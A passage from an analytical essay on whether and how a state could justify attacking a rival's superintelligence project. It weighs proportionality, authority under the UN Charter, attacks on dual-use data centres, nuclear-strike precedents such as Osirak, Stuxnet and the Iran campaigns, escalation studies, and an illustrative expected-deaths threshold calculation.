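Philosophers distinguish two kinds of proportionality, as Rodin explained to Gildea. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to the attacker. If a man is about to slap you and you can stop him only by shooting him, you have to put up with the slap. Wide proportionality concerns harm to other people, such as a family living beside a military target.

Killing B's leaders would be proportionate if they were knowingly taking a large risk with billions of lives. But a strike on a data centre would mostly kill other people. McMahan argues that the less responsible someone is for a threat, the harder it is to justify killing him to avert it. He was writing about conscripts who know nothing of their government's plans, and a data-centre technician is in much the same position.

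A neighbour who has nothing to do with the project is not liable at all. A can justify killing her only as a lesser evil. A must accept that she has a right not to be harmed, and argue that respecting that right would lead to something much worse.

McMahan imagines a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. McMahan thinks locking the boy up for life might be permissible but would still be unjust to him. We would owe him compensation, and might have to go to great lengths to make his life as normal and happy as we could. By the same reasoning, A would owe a great deal to the families of bystanders it killed, even if it had been right to attack.

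Some people would bear far more of the danger than others, even though any number of bystanders may seem small beside eight billion people. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the strike lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people.

A could then tell most people in C that the strike was good for them. The average person would face an extra 1-in-800 chance of dying in the war but escape a 1-in-100 chance of dying because of B's AI. This argument is much less convincing to someone who lives next to the data centre, or near a base that B would bomb in reply, because the strike might put her in more danger than it removed.

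### Who may decide

Traditionally, a sovereign ruler could take a country to war. Under the UN Charter, A would need permission from the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The two countries most likely to build superintelligence could therefore each block action against themselves. A can reasonably object that B should not judge its own case.

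Buchanan and Keohane propose a way round the veto. A state that wanted to use preventive force would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would also agree in advance to let an impartial body review the attack. If the reviewers found against the state, it would face penalties, and it might have to set money aside beforehand to cover them. States that had opposed a justified attack could also face penalties. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

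This is much stricter than Article XII of the MIRI draft, which requires no approval beforehand. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that the Council could prevent the attacker from vetoing the findings against it by treating votes about the review as procedural votes, which no country can veto.

The review would be hard to apply to AI. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators could look for weapons and report that there were none. Investigators in the ruins of B's data centre might learn a lot about its AI, but they could not observe what the AI would have done. A penalty would also do little good if the attack had led to a nuclear war.

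The veto may also be useful. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared it to a fuse in an electrical circuit. The veto stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict, which is when acting is most dangerous. Letting a coalition of democracies approve a strike on China would bypass this safeguard.

Dipert values other countries' approval mainly as evidence. If A can't persuade friendly governments, especially those with their own intelligence services, it probably doesn't know as much as it thinks. This test works well for a danger that is supposed to threaten everyone, because governments in C would have every reason to support a strike if they believed B's project was about to kill their people and the strike would stop it. If they heard the evidence and still objected, A should doubt its own judgment.

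On any of these views, a company would have no authority to act alone. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts its own approach with an older proposal in which a single actor, perhaps not even a state, would use advanced AI to do something like "melting all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. Such an actor would be deciding for the whole world that the danger was real and that this was the right remedy, and nobody could hold it to account.

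### Data centres that serve both hospitals and armies

Data centres have already become targets in war. In early March 2026, during the American-led war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate military attack on such commercial data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran two days after news of the attack.

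An army may lawfully attack a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. Iran said the Amazon centres were supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work, but no public evidence supports this claim. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages. Moffet and Travers think Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. They have too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran, but warn that such attacks may be indiscriminate.

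Armies now rent computing power from companies that also serve hospitals, banks and waterworks, and a missile can't destroy only the military servers in a shared building. Even if an army uses the building, the attacker still has to judge whether the harm to patients and others would be excessive.

A would first have to show that B's data centre was a military target. If a company there is training an AI to sell to the public, it may be doing nothing for B's army. The danger that the AI will escape and kill everyone doesn't count as a contribution to military action. A can argue that the law also covers a building's intended future use, and that no government would leave a superintelligence out of its military plans. That is plausible for a secret state project, but if possible future use were enough, almost any large data centre could become a target.

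Supporters of a strike might say that the law should treat a civilian project that endangers everyone as a special case. The police may storm a private laboratory that is making nerve gas, even though it is not a military base. The police, though, can clear the street and arrest the staff. A could come closest to this by warning everyone to leave and then bombing an isolated building, which might kill nobody. But B could use the warning to copy its AI to another site, so A would be tempted to attack without one.

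Moffet and Travers argue that states should keep military computing physically separate from civilian computing. If B trained its most advanced AI in a separate building, A could more easily spare the hospitals. Sabotage might spare them too. Moffet and Travers cite the Tallinn Manual, which says it is indiscriminate to damage a mostly civilian data centre to reach its military servers if a more focused cyberattack would work. On this criterion, at least, A should prefer careful sabotage to bombing.

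The building might not be in B. UNIDIR points out that an army's computing may run in neutral countries, which could draw an enemy into attacking them. The same could happen with an AI project, since Chinese laboratories rent chips in data centres in Malaysia. Bombing one of those data centres would kill people in C directly.

### If every state may use the same licence

If state A may bomb state B's AI project, other states may bomb A's in the same circumstances. McMahan makes this point about the 2003 Iraq war. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and used threatening language. Critics replied that all this was also true of the United States. No one in the administration would have agreed that Iraq could therefore attack America.

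The problem is just as awkward for AI, because American companies lead the field. If a state may attack the most advanced project because it could escape control, the first lawful target would probably be in the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical scenario. An American company, working with the government, builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American AI development slows down. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, the United States accepts monitoring, mostly of its own AI development, and China may get a share of the benefits.

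Many Americans would call this blackmail, and might say that the United States can be trusted with superintelligence but China can't. But McMahan observes that citizens of most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and the threats they make are just. And if the danger is that people will lose control of the AI, the builder's good intentions would not prevent that.

Rodin told Gildea that he sees a paradox in announcing a policy of preventive war. If intending and preparing to attack are enough to justify a preventive strike, then a state that announces it will make such strikes, and prepares for them, seems to give its rivals a reason to strike first. If A draws up plans to bomb B's data centre, B can cite those plans as grounds for bombing A's airfields.

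The paradox is also a problem for MAIM, which works only if rivals believe that a state is ready to attack. A might answer that B can avoid an attack by stopping work on its AI. That is a good answer if B has no right to build the AI, but otherwise A's threat is no better than any other demand backed by force.

Dipert is less worried about giving every state the same licence to use preventive force. He ran computer simulations of a repeated contest in which two players could attack or hold back. Some players retaliated only after an attack. Others often struck first when an attack was coming, but sometimes struck by mistake. The players who struck first often did better, and some versions of their strategy reduced total destruction. But once well over 10 per cent of their preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction rose.

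Dipert says this limit depends heavily on the numbers he chose, and he doesn't claim to have proved that such a policy would work in practice. His players also fought for thousands of rounds, and two nuclear powers might not survive a single round. Taken at face value, his result would require governments to be right roughly nine times in ten. They were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, which would have been much easier to assess than a future superintelligence.

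A narrower licence would be easier to defend. A state could use force only if it had given up superintelligence itself, had offered B inspections on equal terms and had persuaded independent governments that the danger was real. States that met these conditions could use force against any country's project, including those of the United States and China. Neither of those countries could use force under this rule while racing to build superintelligence. But a government that met all three conditions could still be mistaken about B's project, and its air strike could start a nuclear war.

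## What past attacks and current studies show about success and escalation

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it. The nearest precedents are bombings and sabotage by one state to keep another from building a nuclear weapon. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear sites up to then: one in Norway during the Second World War, one in Iraq and one in Syria. The count excludes covert sabotage and raids that were part of a larger war.

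### Iraq, Syria and Norway

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981 killed eleven people. Iraq, already fighting a long war with Iran, did not strike back. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel ten years later, but that was an attempt to draw Israel into the Gulf War.

Israel's raid destroyed the Osiraq reactor, as Israel had said it would. *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, calls the raid successful by that measure. But the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

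Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to study what happened after the raid. She concludes that Iraq had no programme to build a weapon before it. The reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they would need if the country later acquired a more suitable one. After the raid, Iraq started a secret weapons programme. It had to take a slower technical route and wasted a great deal of effort, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 people to 7,000. He was an unreliable witness on other matters, so that figure needs some caution.

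Iraq's nuclear ambitions ended because it invaded Kuwait, lost a war and had to admit inspectors who took its facilities apart, not because of Israel's 1981 raid. Israel could not have planned any of those events in 1981. Israel's defenders can argue that Saddam Hussein might have ordered a bomb even without the raid, and would then have started with a reactor and a trained staff. Nobody can rule that out, and Braut-Hegghammer herself calls the raid's effects mixed.

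Of the past attacks, Israel's strike on Syria went best for the attacker. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar that was almost certainly a reactor, built with North Korean help. Reports that North Korean workers died there were never confirmed. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried to build another reactor. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so President Assad could choose not to respond without admitting a humiliation.

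Braut-Hegghammer suggests why an attack might work in one country and backfire in another. A state that has barely started, and must buy its equipment abroad, may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. Results are mixed for states between these two stages. Syria fits the first case because it had almost no nuclear industry of its own, but it fell into civil war in 2011, so the raid's long-term effect cannot be separated from that of the state's collapse.

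China and the United States are at the advanced end of this scale in AI. If her hypothesis carries over, an attack on either country would be more likely to speed up its project than to end it. She offers the hypothesis only as a plausible guess from very few cases.

The Norwegian case shows the danger of acting on bad information. Norwegian commandos damaged the heavy-water plant at Vemork in February 1943 without killing anyone. A later American air raid and the sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water together killed more than 30 Norwegian civilians, whose occupied country the Allies were trying to free. After the war it turned out that Germany had been nowhere near a bomb. The Allies could not have known this, and because they were already at war, they did not have to worry about starting one.

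### Sabotage by software

Stuxnet is a more appealing example for someone who wants to stop a project without a war. The computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged machines Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It is not known to have killed anyone, although gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in the same years.

Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials claimed a delay of up to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising, and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it then fixed.

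Iran's response to the Stuxnet worm was slow and deniable. American officials blamed Iran for a wave of cyberattacks on American banks and for wiping some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, in 2012. Neither led to war. The worm also spread far beyond Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but it did little harm to computers it wasn't targeting.

So covert sabotage was much less dangerous than bombing, but it also achieved less, and it did not make Iran give up either. Five years after the worm's discovery, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a negotiated agreement, in return for relief from sanctions. Some officials think the delay helped by giving diplomats time. Gaining time for diplomacy is also the best argument for sabotaging an AI project, provided that A uses that time to negotiate.

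### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The largest test came in June 2025, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement and Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits. Over twelve days Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited.

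Iranian officials said more than 1,000 people were killed. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired a salvo at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence report, to as much as two years, from the Pentagon.

About eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. Whatever their other aims, neither government seems to have thought the first campaign had settled the matter. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that key sites were badly damaged, but Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. This time Iran's retaliation reached the Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and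 Bahrain, whose customers had no say in the decision to bomb Iran.

The attackers now know less about Iran's programme than they did before they bombed it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. A year later, the agency had no information about the uranium stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms and reports that Iranian officials reject proposals to send it abroad. The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

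*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) describes a meeting at which the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) reports that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. Iran may only be bargaining, but this is close to what Braut-Hegghammer warned of in 2011, when she wrote that attacks could drive a programme underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security.

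The strikes on Iran destroyed plants that had taken decades to build. They may have succeeded in keeping Iran from having a bomb in 2026, though it is hard to say whether Iran would have built one by then. They have not given anyone confidence that Iran will still be without one in 2028.

### When states decide to attack

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, even among enemies. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which governments bombed nuclear facilities or considered it. His earlier statistical study with Sarah Kreps, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if it had fought the other country before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy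 interests.

States attack the programmes of governments they already fear. This makes sense if the danger is that a rival will use its weapon, but much less sense if the danger is an accident. A superintelligence that escaped from a British laboratory would be as deadly to Americans as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, but if this pattern held, the United States would consider bombing only the Chinese laboratory. When a government says it must stop a rival's AI because the AI might escape, it is fair to ask what that government is doing about its allies' AI.

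The cases are also not a random sample. Governments tend to attack when they expect the raid to work and the target to be too weak to retaliate much. Israel bombed Iraq while it was at war with Iran, and Syria, which preferred to act as if nothing had happened. When the target looked more dangerous, governments usually didn't attack. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. Soviet officials floated the idea in 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons, but didn't attack either. The low level of retaliation in the cases above is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed China now.

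### What is different about AI

Iran could hide its uranium, but an AI developer can also copy its models. A training run produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which the developer can store in several countries at once. If an attacker destroys the building where the developer trained its best model, the developer may have lost a few weeks of work and the use of some chips.

The chips are harder to replace, especially for a Chinese company, which would face export controls and a small domestic supply of advanced chips. An American company that lost a data centre could order more chips from Nvidia and rent others in the meantime. So a strike might delay China for longer than the United States, which is a problem for the idea that the two countries could deter each other equally well. Over time, better algorithms would make up for lost chips, as they do for chips withheld by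 export controls.

AI is in some respects an easier target than a nuclear programme, since a large data centre would be hard to bury under a mountain, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. But there are many data centres, and most do ordinary commercial work. Karl Mueller writes in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that crippling the American AI industry by force would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks".

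Israel and the United States knew roughly how much uranium Iran had in early 2025 because the IAEA had been measuring it. No inspector visits B's AI facilities, so A would have no comparable figure for B's AI before an attack and no good way of telling afterwards how much the attack had achieved.

The greatest difference is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and no state has ever bombed the nuclear programme of a country that could respond with them. Supporters of a strike can correctly point out that nuclear powers don't automatically answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and Ukrainian drones damaged Russian nuclear bombers on their airfields in 2025, without a nuclear response. But Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons and were responding to attacks on themselves. There is no precedent for a peacetime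 strike by one nuclear superpower on the other's most prized industry.

### How likely is an attack over AI?

Patell and Guest note that published opinion on the danger of a preventive war over AI ranges from Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think such a war is very likely, to two researchers at RAND, who think it isn't.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which a state might attack. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but higher when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

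The second conclusion matters for the question of restraint. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the attacker is more likely to be a country that already has AGI and wants nobody else to have it than, as people usually imagine, a frightened country trying to stop a rival from finishing first. One probable reason is that a country with AGI would have better means of attack and would know what it stood to lose. It could hardly describe the attack as abstaining from dangerous technology, since it would already have that technology itself.

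Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sets out their framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). It has four parts: how leaders expect the balance of power to change, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

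Clark argues that persuading governments to take AI seriously could make an attack more likely, because a president might bomb another country over superintelligence once advisers have convinced him that it is coming and will decide everything. Mueller accordingly advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, though he admits that companies looking for investors have every reason to do so.

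Keeping governments ignorant about AI would be foolish, since they would then also overlook the danger of losing control of it. But campaigners can choose to stress the fear of an accident, which gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to slow down together, rather than the fear of one country's dominance, which mainly gives each a reason to stop the other.

Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack looks less worthwhile, whereas MAIM requires the opposite.

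*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is much more pessimistic, but its argument depends on an assumption behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, that the first country to get there will gain a decisive military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset. The paper argues that if China or Russia believed this too, waiting would make their survival depend on the United States, and a full-scale war would be just as bad. But a limited attack, by cyberattack, conventional missiles or perhaps even small nuclear weapons, might remove the American lead without provoking the worst response, since the United States would not want a nuclear war either. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a rational government might take that risk.

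They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the argument for racing. The project might stay secret, which its size makes unlikely. Or the rivals might believe that they could win, in which case the United States can't count on winning. This is a good argument against anyone who wants to race because the prize is absolute power, but it has less force against someone who expects large, ordinary benefits from AI.

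In his chapter for Perry World House, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, rejects the assumption that AGI would free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A state that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade or blackmail, however capable the enemy's AI is. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a harbour. He therefore sees less reason for panic about who gets AGI first. People who fear that nobody will control the AI will find little reassurance in his argument.

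Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they don't rule it out, because the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a similar gamble is most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. A war over Taiwan could then include attacks on data centres that neither side would have launched otherwise.

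Chinese leaders may not share these fears. According to IAPS, influential people in China doubt more often than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be happy to let the Americans build it first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use. In either case, China would have little reason to attack.

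Mueller is fairly confident that deterrence will go on preventing large wars, because the harm they would do is obvious. He is more worried about small attacks. These may take so few resources that even a poor chance of success looks worth taking, and a government may believe nobody will trace them. A small attack can grow into a war that neither side would have chosen. He advises governments against secretly attacking a serious adversary unless they are ready for the consequences of being found out.

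Exercises and models also point to small attacks. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, sabotage was frequent but stopped neither side. In "Two Moonshots", a scenario that Predd and colleagues report on, players who thought that the first to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Adding the option of a first strike makes the game less stable.

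None of this evidence provides a measured probability. Participants in an exercise know that nobody will die, and a model's results depend on the payoffs its maker chooses. When RAND's researchers call the risk of war low, they are making a considered judgment about scenarios that have never happened, and mostly about whether a state would attack. Deciding whether a state should attack requires estimating the chance that an attack would lead to a wider war, which could be high even if attacks are unlikely.

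### Weighing an attack

Invented figures can show how much depends on each judgment. Let *p* be the chance that B's project, left alone, kills all eight billion people. A's attack has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project and adds a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people. If A stops a project that would have gone well, 200 million people die whom AI would have saved. That is about a third of the deaths that Bostrom's daily figure implies over ten years.

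In millions of expected deaths, the attack prevents 0.3 × 8,000 × *p*, or 2,400*p*. The war costs 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. The lost cures cost 0.3 × 200 × (1 − *p*), or 60(1 − *p*), because A destroys them only if it succeeds and only if the project would have gone well. The two sides balance when

2,400*p* = 50 + 60(1 − *p*),

which makes *p* about 4.5 per cent. Above that, the attack saves lives on average.

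This is a low threshold. More than a third of the AI researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. If only the number of lives mattered, then on these figures many of them would have to favour an attack.

If a death A causes counts ten times as much as a death A fails to prevent, the right-hand side becomes 500 + 600(1 − *p*) and the threshold rises to about 37 per cent. But this treats the lost cures as harm that A does, which is disputed. If only the war deaths count tenfold, the threshold is about 23 per cent. The number ten is also arbitrary, but it shows that a strong version of the distinction can change the answer without ruling out force altogether.

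The table varies the attack's chance of success and the added risk of war. Each figure in the last three columns is the lowest *p* at which the attack would be worthwhile.

| Chance of stopping the project | Added risk of war | All deaths count equally | War deaths count tenfold | War deaths and lost cures count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 4.5% | 23% | 37% |
| 60% | 5% | 3.5% | 13% | 28% |
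| 10% | 5% | 8.5% | 63% | 70% |
| 30% | 1% | 2.8% | 6.5% | 23% |
| 30% | 20% | 11% | 84% | 87% |
| 10% | 20% | 27% | Never | Never |

Someone who thinks B's project is almost certain to kill everyone would attack in every row except the last, and would attack in that row too if they counted all deaths equally. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent would not attack in any row. People whose estimates fall in between could agree about the danger but disagree about attacking, because they expect different things from Beijing or Washington or have different views about doing harm.

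In the first row, with all deaths counting equally, the lost cures matter about as much as the war. Leaving out the cures would lower the threshold from 4.5 to about 2 per cent. The war matters more than the cures if the attack has only a 10 per cent chance of working or carries a 20 per cent risk of war. If war deaths alone count tenfold, the war matters more in every row.

The calculation overstates the case for A's attack in several ways. First, it assumes that the project stops for good. Iraq and Iran both carried on after their sites were bombed, and an AI project would be easier to restart. If a successful attack instead delays B by three years, and safety researchers use that time to cut the danger by a quarter, the attack prevents only 600*p* million deaths. A shorter delay also means that fewer people die because cures come late, say 60 million instead of 200 million. If all deaths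 count equally, the threshold rises from 4.5 to about 11 per cent.

A failed attack could also make B more dangerous. B might resume in secret, without outside critics or inspectors, and rush to finish before the next raid. If this raised the chance of disaster by only two percentage points in the 70 per cent of cases where the attack fails, it would add 112 million expected deaths and raise the original threshold to about 9 per cent. An increase of five points would raise the threshold to about 16 per cent.

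If a third country or A's own companies are also building superintelligence, stopping B removes only the danger that B adds, which may be close to nothing.

However, the calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, while a war that killed a billion people would leave seven billion survivors. Giving future people much weight would lower the threshold towards zero, so that almost any risk from B would seem to justify an attack. Barnett would refuse to count them. Even people who do count them have reason to be uneasy about an argument that would let a government risk a billion lives over a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

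A would also choose the inputs itself. Governments that want to attack tend to expect the raid to work and the other side to give way, and nobody in C would be able to question the figures. Honest experts could easily disagree over whether the risk of war is 5 or 20 per cent, and that difference can move the threshold from 23 per cent to 84 per cent.

Finally, the calculation compares attacking only with doing nothing. A could also offer B a joint pause, reassure it about American or Chinese intentions, or spend more on safety. At a danger of 5 per cent, if one of these had a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project and carried no risk of war, it would save about 21 million lives on average, after allowing for lost cures. The attack in the first row would save about 13 million, although it is three times as likely to succeed.
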